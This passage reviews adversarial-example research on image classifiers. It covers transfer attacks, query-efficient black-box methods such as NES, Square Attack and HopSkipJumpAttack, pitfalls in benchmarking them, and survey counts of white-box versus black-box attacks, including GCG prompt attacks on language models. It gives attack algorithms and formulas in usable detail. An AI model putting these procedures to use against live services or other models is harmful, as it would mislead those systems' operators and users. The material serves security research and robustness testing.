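The remaining option is to improve the substitute. DRA fine-tunes it so that its gradients more closely follow the distribution of images in each class. Some researchers instead train a generator, a network that produces the perturbation directly.

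The table gives unweighted averages of Wang and colleagues' results on the seven undefended models other than ResNet-50.

| What the attack changes | Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one step | Fast gradient sign method | 29% |
| Nothing, ten steps | I-FGSM | 20% |
| Gradient | MI-FGSM | 34% |
| Gradient | MEF | 87% |
| Input | DIM | 51% |
| Input | OPS | 96% |
| Loss | BFA | 81% |
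| Substitute | DRA | 88% |

Wang and colleagues warn against ranking one group above another, since an attacker can combine them. The budget is also four times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. When Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum ran OPS with the smaller budget in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the average error rate of undefended ImageNet models rose from 24% to 68%, well below the rate in the table.

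Using several substitutes at once also helps, because a perturbation that misleads all of them is less likely to depend on the details of one. Liu and colleagues introduced the idea by averaging the models' predicted probabilities, and later attacks average their logits or losses. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM misled four transformers on an average of 23% of images with ResNet-50 as the only substitute, and 54% with four convolutional networks as substitutes.

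### Targeted goals and cleaned images

Targeted attacks transfer less well, because the target model has to make one particular mistake. When Wang and colleagues' basic method for combining several substitutes had to produce a chosen label, it succeeded on less than 1% of images for each of the four transformers. On the seven undefended models in the table, the average success rate of OPS fell from 96% for untargeted attacks to 24% for targeted ones. The average for L2T, which searches for the best combination of image transformations at each step, fell only from 85% to 78%, but the targeted version ran for 300 steps instead of ten.

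Against an adversarially trained model, the targeted OPS attack succeeded on 45.2% of images, while every other targeted attack succeeded on at most 0.3%. The OPS rate is higher than its targeted rate on any of the seven undefended models, so the result needs checking.

Preprocessing can also remove part of a perturbation. DiffPure, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean each image before classification, limited MI-FGSM to a 13.3% success rate, even when the attack was untargeted. It was much less effective against OPS, which reached 88.9%. Saving an image can also alter the perturbation, because some studies use adversarial examples with fractional pixel values that ordinary image files cannot store. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving the examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them.

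### Comparing attacks by steps or by running time

Researchers usually give every attack the same number of steps, typically ten for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues object that real attackers have limited time or computing power and no reason to stop after a set number of steps. They took 11 attacks that build on I-FGSM and used them to make DenseNet201, another convolutional network, predict a chosen label. They ran the attacks first for 100 steps and then for 30 minutes per batch of images.

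With the extra steps, the success rate of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with varied inputs, rose from under 20% at 40 steps to nearly 80%. Reaching that level still took less time than 40 steps of a competing attack, Admix-FGSM. The success rate of a stronger attack, SMIMI-FGSM, rose from about 75% to about 85%.

Measuring time also changed the ranking. MIDI-FGSM was slightly worse than an attack called SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps, but better after the same running time, because MIDI-FGSM's steps each took about half as long.

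An attacker who cannot query the target doesn't know when to stop iterating. In these tests, the attacks succeeded on the substitutes almost immediately, long before they reached their highest success rate on the target. The loss on the substitutes didn't show when to stop either. Against an adversarially trained target, the success rate peaked after about ten steps, but the loss on the substitutes kept rising until the end of the run.

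Wang and colleagues still fix the number of steps in their 2026 benchmark, although many recent attacks compute gradients for several copies of the image at every step. They recommend that researchers report this extra computation. They also found that some newer attacks do worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 55% on the seven undefended models, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 32% and 38%.

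### Published models as substitutes

A transfer attack runs a white-box attack on a substitute model, so better white-box methods can also help attackers who have no access to the target's internals. For example, Fenaux and colleagues ran AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard white-box test, against undefended CIFAR-10 models that anyone can download, then tried the altered images on other undefended models. The targets' average error rate rose from 6% to 97%.

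Published weights, including those of defended models, can therefore help someone attack a closed model. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks across 181 public models, with both defended and undefended substitutes. The table shows the average number of percentage points the nine attacks added to the target's error rate. The ranges cover three defended substitutes for each dataset.

| Target | Undefended substitutes | Defended substitutes |
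|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7 to 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 to 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4 to 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 to 4.4 |

Attackers did best when the substitute matched the target. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended substitutes, which made defended targets look safer than they were. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack added 4.6 points with an undefended substitute and 17.2 points with a defended one.

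*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports that perturbations from adversarially trained models transfer better than those from standard models. Fenaux and colleagues' average results support this only for defended targets. They also found no consistent benefit from choosing a more robust defended substitute.

A company could try to hide whether its model is defended. In a game-theoretic analysis of these results, Fenaux and colleagues found that revealing this information helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but by at most 1.04 percentage points.

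It is less clear how well these results apply to closed commercial models. Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic kind, partly because training data usually comes from public sources. Suya and colleagues, however, say the data behind commercial services is often proprietary, and that attacks can become much less effective when the substitute's data differs from the target's. In their survey, about 70 papers on attacks without queries assume a substitute trained on the target's own data distribution, and only 14 assume partial or no overlap. They found no transfer attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data from a different distribution, although they expect this situation to be common in practice.

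## Black-box attacks through queries

In a query-based attack, the attacker tests each change on the target itself, so no substitute model is needed. The main drawback is the number of queries required, which depends on how much information the target's answers contain.

### Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

An attacker who can read all the scores can measure the gradient without seeing inside the model. They raise one input value slightly and query the target, then lower the same value by the same amount and query again. The difference between the two losses gives the slope for that value:

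∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small number, and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so only the i-th input value changes. The attacker computes the loss J from the returned scores. This method, called central differences, takes two queries per input value.

| Colour image | Input values | Queries for one gradient | Queries for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
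| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 61,440 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 301,056 | 3,010,560 |
| 299 by 299 | 268,203 | 536,406 | 5,364,060 |

A white-box attacker needs ten backward passes for the same ten steps, whatever the size of the image.

Queries can also cost money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* gives the example of Clarifai, an image-recognition company, which in 2018 charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its models after the first 2,500. At that price, a single gradient for a 299 by 299 image would cost about $1,280.

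An attacker can save queries by measuring only some of the pixels. *ZOO* (Chen, 2017) estimates the slope for a few pixels at a time and updates only those. It also searches for a coarser perturbation with fewer values and concentrates on the pixels that matter most. Targeted attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers still took millions of queries.

### Estimating the gradient from random directions

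Instead of changing one pixel, the attacker can change all of them at once in a random pattern. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, did this with a method called natural evolution strategies (NES):

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

F is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, such as the probability of the target class. Each uᵢ is a random pattern with one normally distributed number per input value, σ sets the size of the change, and n is the number of patterns. The difference in brackets measures how quickly F rises or falls along the pattern. The formula multiplies each pattern by this slope and takes the mean, which on average equals the gradient. The attacker then uses the estimate g in projected gradient descent.

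A rough calculation for the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs shows how this saves queries. With 50 queries, an attacker who tests single pixels learns 25 signs, and moving those 25 pixels shifts the score by about 0.008. An attacker who tests 25 random patterns gets only about 54% of the signs right but can move every pixel, which shifts the score by about 0.07.

With 6,144 queries, the pixel-by-pixel method works better because it gets every gradient sign right, while random patterns get about 84% right. Random patterns therefore help most when the attacker can succeed without an accurate gradient.

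In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, rough gradient estimates were usually enough for the attack to succeed. Their targeted attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average of 4,910 queries, fewer than central differences require for one gradient. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 99.2% of images with an average of 24,780 queries, less than a twentieth of the number required for one full gradient.

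The attack needs many more queries if the adversarial example must still fool the model after the image is changed. Ilyas and colleagues used an average of 3.78 million queries per image to make ten ImageNet pictures keep the wrong label when rotated by up to 30 degrees, with a larger perturbation budget of 0.1.

### Using NES with less feedback

If the target returns only its top few scores, the attacker may not see the score of the class they want. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* solves this by starting from a photograph of the target class, so that class's score is visible. The attack then moves the photograph towards the original image in small steps. Between steps, it uses NES to raise the target class's score and keep it among the top few.

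When the model returns only a label, the attacker has no score to raise and has to construct a substitute. They add different random noise to each of 50 copies of the current image and count how many the model still assigns to the target class. An image well inside the target class's region keeps its label more often than one near the edge, so the attacker can try to raise this count instead.

The table gives results for targeted attacks on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, again with an L∞ budget of 0.05.

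| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top score only | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only attack takes so many queries because it queries dozens of noisy copies of an input to approximate one score, and each gradient estimate requires many scores.

The version for top scores also worked on Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that didn't appear to be probabilities. With a budget of 0.1, the researchers started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers. The service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate.

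### Random search

An attacker can also use the scores without estimating a gradient. In random search, they propose a change, query the target once, and keep the change only if it helps. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, measure progress by the margin between the correct class and its closest competitor:

L(x′) = f_y(x′) − max{fₖ(x′) : k ≠ y}

Here f_y is the score of the correct class y, and fₖ is the score of class k. The photograph scored at 62% cat and 31% fox has a margin of 31 points. If a change produces 58% cat and 35% fox, the margin falls to 23 points and the attacker keeps the change. The label changes when the margin falls below zero.

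For an L∞ budget of ε, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Inside it, set the change in each colour channel to either +ε or −ε.
3. Query the target. Keep the new square if the margin is smaller, and otherwise undo it.
4. Return to step 2, using smaller squares as the attack continues, until the label changes or the query budget runs out.

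On a 224 by 224 image, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels wide to three over a 10,000-query attack. Almost every pixel value differs from the original by the full ε throughout, because earlier work had found that this was typical of successful L∞ perturbations.

The shape of the changes greatly affects how many queries an attack needs. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several versions on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took an average of 401 queries. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour channel a single sign within the square reduced it to 73. Their explanation is that convolutional networks process images through small square filters, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions.

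The final version succeeded on every ResNet-50 image, with a median of 11 queries. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the random stripes alone succeeded on at least half the images. These attacks were untargeted, the models had no defence, and people could see the changes. With a budget of 4/255, which makes the changes imperceptible, the median for ResNet-50 rose to 213 queries and the attack failed on 0.3% of images.

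Targeted attacks need many more queries. On Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05, the median was 24 queries for an untargeted attack and 2,859 for a targeted one. That is still about a quarter of the 11,550 NES needed with the same ε and type of model. For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with cross-entropy. They suspect that with 1,000 classes, the target's closest competitor keeps changing, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out.

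Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it, and researchers also use it to check defences.

### Walking along the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only the model's predicted label cannot tell whether a small change to a correctly classified image has helped. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduces the Boundary Attack, which avoids this problem by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong and moving it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

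For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise. For a targeted attack, it is a picture of the target class. Each step has two parts:

1. Move in a random direction that keeps the distance from the original the same, and query the target.
2. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for steps of that length, and the attack shortens them.

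The perturbations it finds are about as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini-Wagner attack with its default settings. On handwritten digits, the Carlini-Wagner attack had the smaller median change, 2.2 × 10⁻³ compared with 3.6 × 10⁻³.

The difference in computation was much larger. For ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack made an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack made 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. DeepFool, another white-box attack, made seven forward and 37 backward passes and found smaller changes than either.

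An attacker can stop much earlier if the change doesn't have to be as small as possible. In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, the attack started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the model still returned "dalmatian".

Brendel and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognition models, using only the name each model returned. These models were harder to mislead than the ImageNet models. Most of the changes to the images were several orders of magnitude larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

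### Estimating direction from labels

The Boundary Attack discards every move that restores the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those failures too. At a point x on the boundary, they test B random directions and compute

v = (1/B) · Σ_b φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Each u_b is a random vector of length one, and δ is a small distance. The function φ is +1 if the model gives a label the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't, so directions that lead further into the wrong class are added and those that lead back to the correct class are subtracted. The resulting average points approximately at right angles to the boundary, which is also the direction of the gradient there.

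The estimate works only near the boundary, so each round of the attack begins by finding the boundary with a binary search between the current image and the original. At the paper's recommended precision, this takes about 26 queries for a 224 by 224 image. The attacker then estimates v from at least 100 queries, with more in later rounds, and takes a step along v, halving the step's length until the image has the wrong label.

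The table compares the two attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. It gives the median L2 distance between the original image and the adversarial example, so smaller is better.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
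| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

For images of this size, a distance of 9.75 corresponds to a typical change of about six brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel value, and 0.84 to about half a level. In both kinds of attack, HopSkipJumpAttack got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000.

Chen and colleagues also compare these distances with white-box results. On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJumpAttack needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the Carlini-Wagner attack's average distance of 0.33. On ImageNet, the untargeted version needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries to match a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, which has a harder goal. The targeted version didn't match it within 25,000 queries.

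Later label-only attacks need fewer queries. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) reports that the SurFree attack can create an adversarial example with 500 or fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions at an approximate distance from the boundary, without locating the boundary exactly along each one. It outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

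### Combining queries with a substitute model

A substitute can reduce the number of queries even if attacks on it rarely transfer. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, use its gradient to guide the sideways moves of the Boundary Attack:

η′ = (1 − w) · η + w · g

Here η is the random move, g is the substitute's gradient adjusted to keep the same distance from the original, and w sets how much the attacker relies on the substitute. If the substitute is misleading, the attack can still make progress through the random move, whereas a pure transfer attack might fail completely.

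Brunner and colleagues also tried two ways of guiding the attack without a substitute model. They replaced independent pixel noise with smooth patterns and used a mask to concentrate changes where the current image differed most from the original. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and counted an attack as successful if the L2 distance fell below 25.89.

| What guides the random moves | Success within 1,000 queries | Success within 15,000 queries |
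|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 33% |
| Substitute | 6% | 38% |
| Smooth patterns | 8% | 57% |
| Smooth patterns and mask | 9% | 80% |
| Smooth patterns, mask and substitute | 10% | 85% |

A pure transfer attack using projected gradient descent succeeded on only 9% of images, even with 15,000 queries. The substitute helped the combined attack, but much less than the smooth patterns and the mask did. At 10,000 queries, the combined attack succeeded slightly more often without the substitute (72%) than with it (69%).

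An attacker can also use a substitute model to choose where a query-based attack starts. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) first compute adversarial examples on local models. If an example doesn't mislead the target, it becomes the starting point for a query-based attack. The attacker then uses the target's answers as training labels to improve the local models, which can produce better starting points for later images. The attacker can also work on the most promising images first, which saves queries when any successful image is enough.

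### How to compare query-based attacks

Some researchers fix the perturbation budget and report how often the attack succeeds within a query limit, along with the mean or median number of queries. Square Attack reports its results this way, usually with a limit of 10,000 queries. Others, including Chen and colleagues, fix the number of queries and report the size of the perturbation. According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation tends to work better for minimizing the perturbation, while gradient-free attacks do better when the perturbation budget is fixed.

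Converting between L2 and L∞ limits can be misleading. Brunner and colleagues chose their L2 limit of 25.89 because it is the distance when every value in a 299 by 299 colour image changes by 0.05. But an image can meet that limit while some of its pixels change by far more than 0.05, so an attack that succeeds under the L2 limit may fail under the L∞ limit used for NES.

Query counts usually cover only successful attacks, which can make an attack that fails on difficult images look efficient. In an L2 test on ResNet-50, SimBA averaged 582 queries and Square Attack 616, but SimBA failed on 12.7% of images and Square Attack on only 0.7%. On the images where both of these and a third attack succeeded, SimBA averaged 563 queries and Square Attack 287. If each failure counted as the full 10,000 queries, the overall averages would be about 1,780 for SimBA and 680 for Square Attack.

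A low median can also hide images on which an attack needs many queries or fails. On Inception-v3, one version of DFO, an evolutionary attack, had a median of 20 queries, slightly below Square Attack's 24. However, DFO's mean was 424 queries, compared with 197 for Square Attack, and it failed on 2.3% of images, compared with 0.3%.

Errors in test code can change the ranking of attacks too. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published code for Bandits, a gradient-estimation attack, left out a preprocessing step when selecting images. Correcting this lowered the failure rate on VGG-16 from the 8.4% reported in the original paper to 2.0%. Comparisons that used the published figure would have underrated Bandits.

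Mahmood and Rathbun surveyed 20 black-box attacks and found that papers on new attacks often don't compare them directly with other leading methods.

### Untested settings and unequal comparisons

Suya and colleagues sorted the 164 attacks in their survey into 24 threat models, 12 of which had no attacks. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of data, but it overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. The gap in research on transfer attacks therefore extends to query-based attacks with every kind of feedback.

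Attacks that use only the top few scores are also rare, although commercial services commonly return scores in this form. Clarifai's models, for example, return scores for at most 200 classes. Five of the six cells for this kind of feedback were empty, and the sixth contained only the NES attack that starts from a photograph of the target class.

To see whether existing techniques could fill this gap, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to work with only the top score. Their version also starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original. They compared it with the NES attack and SignFlip, a label-only attack, in targeted attacks of up to 100,000 queries.

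The adapted Square Attack did much better than NES as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, which ignores the score, mostly outperformed both. An attacker who can see the top score can always run a label-only attack, so researchers should include such attacks as baselines. There is also a lot of room for improvement, since with 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of images, while attacks that used all the scores succeeded on nearly all of them.

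Comparisons can also be unfair when a new attack has more information than its baseline. ODS-RGF uses substitute models to choose directions for gradient estimation. The paper that introduced it reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which had no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models through a simple hybrid that first tried a transfer attack on each image, then ran Square Attack only where the transfer failed.

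| Attack | Uses substitutes | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The hybrid needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Most of the reduction probably came from images on which the transfer attack worked immediately. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* had also described the idea of starting from transfer attacks before the ODS-RGF paper came out.

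Suya and colleagues also tested an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new query using a statistical model of earlier answers. The paper introducing this attack claimed strong results with few queries but didn't compare it with RayS, a label-only attack published at the same conference a year earlier. In an untargeted test on Inception-v3 with label-only feedback, the Bayesian attack did succeed more often than RayS at low query counts. RayS did much better for the same running time, because the Bayesian attack needs a lot of local computation to choose each query. With access to all the scores, Square Attack beat the Bayesian attack on both queries and running time.

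## How common white-box research is, and what makes it convenient

Researchers who review this field often describe it as mostly white-box. That description fits the field's early years and how researchers test defences, but the evidence for it is much weaker for today's attack papers. White-box attacks make up 52% of the total in the largest count that records access, and about a quarter in a 2026 survey of attacks on language models that also accept images or sound.

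### A near-even split in the largest count

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) built a tool that ranks the attacks most likely to harm a particular machine-learning system. The tool needs success rates from earlier research, so they collected papers published since 2010 in selected leading conferences and journals. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to record the details of every attack in each paper, including whether it was white-box or black-box.

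White-box attacks led overall with 52% of records, but not in every field.

| Field | More common kind | Approximate share of the field's records |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | White-box | 55% |
| Speech | White-box | 55% |
| Text | Black-box | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | Black-box | 55% |
| Networks | Black-box | Up to 60% |

White-box attacks make up 52% of the records in the dataset, which is too close to half to establish that most research is white-box, partly because the dataset counts records rather than papers. A paper that tests white-box and black-box versions of an attack on both images and text produces four records, so the 52% doesn't show how many papers depend on white-box access.

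GPT-4o also made mistakes. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. That score covers everything in a record, so the error rate for the access label alone could be higher or lower. The white-box lead would disappear if GPT-4o mislabelled black-box attacks as white-box more often than the reverse, by a net 2% of all records. Such mistakes are more likely because papers define the two terms differently.

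The overall share of white-box attacks also depends heavily on the mix of fields. Computer vision accounted for 56% of the publications. Suppose 55% of vision records and 45% of all other records are white-box. White-box attacks are then a majority overall only if vision accounts for more than half of the records.

The dataset also combines adversarial examples with other attacks, such as poisoning the training data or copying a model. An attacker who has a model's parameters doesn't need to copy it, so copying attacks usually assume less access. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reviews attacks that copy image classifiers and finds that more of the papers assume a weaker attacker. Including such attacks probably lowers the white-box share, which may be higher than 52% for adversarial examples alone.

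### From early white-box work to a mixture

Fenaux and Kerschbaum write that most research on adversarial attacks in 2017 and 2018 focused on white-box attacks, and that the field has since moved towards black-box and transfer attacks. They don't give yearly counts, so both statements rest on their judgement of the literature. The history of the methods supports their account, since the first effective attacks on neural networks needed gradients.

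The shift toward black-box attacks had begun by 2021. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) identified more than 400 papers from the previous three years at six leading vision and machine-learning venues. It describes black-box attacks as gaining significant popularity in vision research. Shapira and colleagues chart publications by year and field, but they break them down by access only for the period as a whole, so their data don't show when the shift happened or how large it was.

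Fenaux and Kerschbaum also gathered 83 papers on image attacks published in 2022 or later. They compared results from a small selection, and their summary table lists 15 versions of attacks from nine papers. Six of the 15 versions use the target's parameters, or 40%. Counting by paper gives a different impression:

| What the paper includes | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only attacks that use the target's parameters | 2 |
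| Only attacks that don't | 3 |
| Both | 4 |

Six of the nine papers therefore contain a white-box attack, and seven contain an attack that doesn't use the parameters. Both groups are majorities because some papers contain both kinds of attack, so a count needs to specify whether it is counting papers or attacks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum chose the nine papers for quality and relevance, so the proportions may not hold for the other papers they gathered.

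### Defences face white-box tests more often

The evidence that white-box research is common is stronger for defence papers. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) wrote that most defence papers covered white-box attackers well but gave less attention to black-box ones, and cited eight papers as examples. They tested nine recent defences with black-box attacks, and seven improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

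Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine-learning security, 24 of which focus on defences. They similarly report that most defences assume by default that the attacker has perfect knowledge, although they don't give a percentage.

There is a security argument for testing against the strongest attacker, but publishing incentives may also encourage researchers to assume full access. Apruzzese and colleagues say it is unfair that reviewers may reject a paper because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge. They consider a defence against a weaker attacker valuable if that attacker is realistic.

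Researchers writing attack papers have the opposite incentive. An attack that needs less knowledge is more threatening, because it also works on systems that reveal less. Apruzzese and colleagues found that more and more attack papers limit what the attacker knows, how many queries they can send, or which part of the system they can reach. The difference in incentives could explain why defence tests stayed mostly white-box while attack research became more mixed, but nobody in these reviews asked researchers why they chose a particular kind of access.

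The share of papers on defences also differs by venue. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, about 74% of the papers from machine-learning venues deal with defences, compared with 40% from vision venues. The figure was 28% at the security conferences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed. A count of papers from machine-learning conferences would therefore probably find more white-box testing than a count from security conferences.

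### What 88 security papers studied

Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They kept 88 that present attacks on machine learning or defences against them. About half concern adversarial examples, and the rest concern poisoning, copying models, or finding out whether a person's data was in the training set.

Most of the research used similar kinds of data and models:

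- 63% of the papers ran experiments on images, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion.
- 89% considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks.
- 20% experimented on real systems.

Neural networks that process images are well suited to white-box attacks because pixel values can change by small amounts and the networks have gradients. Some other models, such as decision trees, don't use gradients, so gradient-based attacks may not work on them.

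The share of papers that used images fell from more than 75% in 2019 to about half in 2021. Audio became much more common, and researchers began to study areas such as games.

The 20% figure is based on a generous definition of a real system, because Apruzzese and colleagues counted very popular published models, such as the object detector YOLO, as well as commercial products. According to the labels in their full table, only ten of the 88 papers tested a closed system, whose code and components users cannot inspect.

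Their appendix also records whether the attacker knows the model's parameters, what kind of data the model takes, what output the attacker sees, and what access the attacker has to the training data. These records don't provide the missing count of white-box papers, because most of the papers consider several attackers and the appendix describes only the weakest one in each.

For example, Xiao and colleagues state that their paper focuses on white-box attacks, but because they also test a black-box attack, the appendix lists an attacker with no knowledge of the parameters. A count based on such entries would greatly understate the amount of white-box research. Apruzzese and colleagues decline to infer a trend from these answers, because every paper considers a different scenario.

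### Counts for language models

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, provide a clearer count. Multimodal models accept other kinds of input besides text, such as images, audio or video. The survey classifies 65 peer-reviewed works by the attacker's access:

| Access | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 36 | 55% |
| White-box | 16 | 25% |
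| Grey-box | 4 | 6% |
| Several kinds | 9 | 14% |

Even if all nine works with several kinds of access included a white-box attack, the total would be only 25 of 65, or 38%. The survey leaves out preprints that have not passed peer review. Its figures also cover more than adversarial examples, because 11 of the works concern poisoning and other attacks on training.

Access to the target is a more likely explanation for the white-box lead in *FRAME*'s vision records than the use of images. Researchers can download most of the image classifiers they study, while many leading multimodal models are available only as closed services. The use of images alone cannot explain the lead, because images or video play a part in 58 of the 65 works.

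For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) built a much larger and broader dataset of attacks on language models, using a language model to extract them from 932 papers. The number of papers rises from three in the first half of 2023 to 305 in the first half of 2026. Part of this increase may come from the underlying database's selection criteria, which are unpublished. When Iyer and colleagues checked the database against the references of an independent survey, they found only eight of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers.

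The dataset doesn't divide attacks into white-box and black-box. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to find text to add to a prompt, appears most often, in 376 papers, or 40% of the total. Some of these papers may only compare GCG with another method, so the figure shows how well known the attack is, not how many papers depend on gradients.

GCG also shows why it can be hard to classify an attack as white-box or black-box. Iyer and colleagues include only attacks that someone can carry out through a model's ordinary input, without access to its weights. GCG still qualifies, because an attacker can use white-box access to one model to compute the attack text, then enter it into another model without such access.

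### Cheap gradients and paid queries

The best-supported practical reason for white-box research is that computing a gradient takes little compute when the model is fully accessible. A ten-step attack on a small colour photograph needs ten backward passes, compared with 61,440 queries if the attacker has to estimate the gradients pixel by pixel.

Those queries would also cost about $141 for the ten steps at the 2018 price of Clarifai, a commercial service, which was $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. Researchers usually test many images, and repeating the attack on 1,000 of them would cost about $147,000. They might also have to run the attack several times while developing a method.

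Better black-box attacks cost far less. Square Attack averaged 73 queries per image against an undefended ResNet-50, and at that rate attacking 1,000 images would cost about $170. A commercial model might resist the attack better, and a smaller perturbation budget would require more queries. Even so, fees alone cannot explain why so few researchers test live services.

The costs Apruzzese and colleagues found in published work were also modest. Two of the papers they reviewed estimated the cost of their attacks from the prices of popular machine-learning services, and both estimates were a few dollars. These attacks copied models instead of producing adversarial examples. The attack in another paper fooled object detectors with light from commercial projectors, some of which cost a few hundred dollars.

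A researcher can test a black-box attack on a downloaded model by giving the attack only the model's scores or labels. The model runs on the researcher's own computer, so there is no fee for each query. This removes much of the cost difference between black-box and white-box attacks, though white-box attacks still save computing time.

### Public models, permission and repeatable results

Shapira and colleagues suggest that white-box attacks are common in vision and speech because model architectures and datasets are easy to obtain. They attribute the larger share of black-box attacks in text, cybersecurity and networks to the difficulty of obtaining proprietary models and data. Both explanations are plausible, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test them. Other differences between the fields could produce the same pattern, since text is harder to change by small amounts and some security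 systems use models without gradients.

Public models make white-box experiments possible, but they are just as useful for black-box research, as Fenaux and colleagues' transfer tests show. Easy access to models helps explain why researchers test downloaded classifiers instead of live services, but it explains less well why they use the classifiers' gradients.

A service's terms may also forbid attacks, and researchers may legally need the owner's permission to run them. Apruzzese and colleagues found that more than 80% of the papers they reviewed attacked models or systems that the researchers had built themselves. They conjecture that this is because permission to use commercial systems for research is hard to get. As an example of the effort involved, they cite Nassi and colleagues, who attacked the object-recognition system in real autonomous cars and explained what they had to do to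 test it.

None of the 88 papers attacked an "invisible" system, where ordinary users see only delayed or indirect effects. Apruzzese and colleagues say that non-disclosure agreements typically protect such systems. But their review records what researchers tested and doesn't include interviews about projects they abandoned or avoided, so it can't show how often legal limits changed a researcher's plans.

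There is a stronger case that live services make results harder to repeat. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update many influential language models without announcing it. If an attack works in March and fails in June, an outside researcher may not know whether the company changed the model, added a filter or blocked that attack. With a downloaded model, another researcher can check the original result on the same parameters.

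Closed systems also make it harder to explain why an attack worked. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of an attack on Google Translate that caused wrong translations by changing particular characters. The researchers could not tell whether the fault was in the translation model or in the processing before it. Someone with access to the whole system could examine each part separately.

Even with a downloaded model, others may need the attack code to repeat an experiment. Only 51% of the 88 papers released their code, although the share rose from about 25% in 2019 to 65% in 2021.

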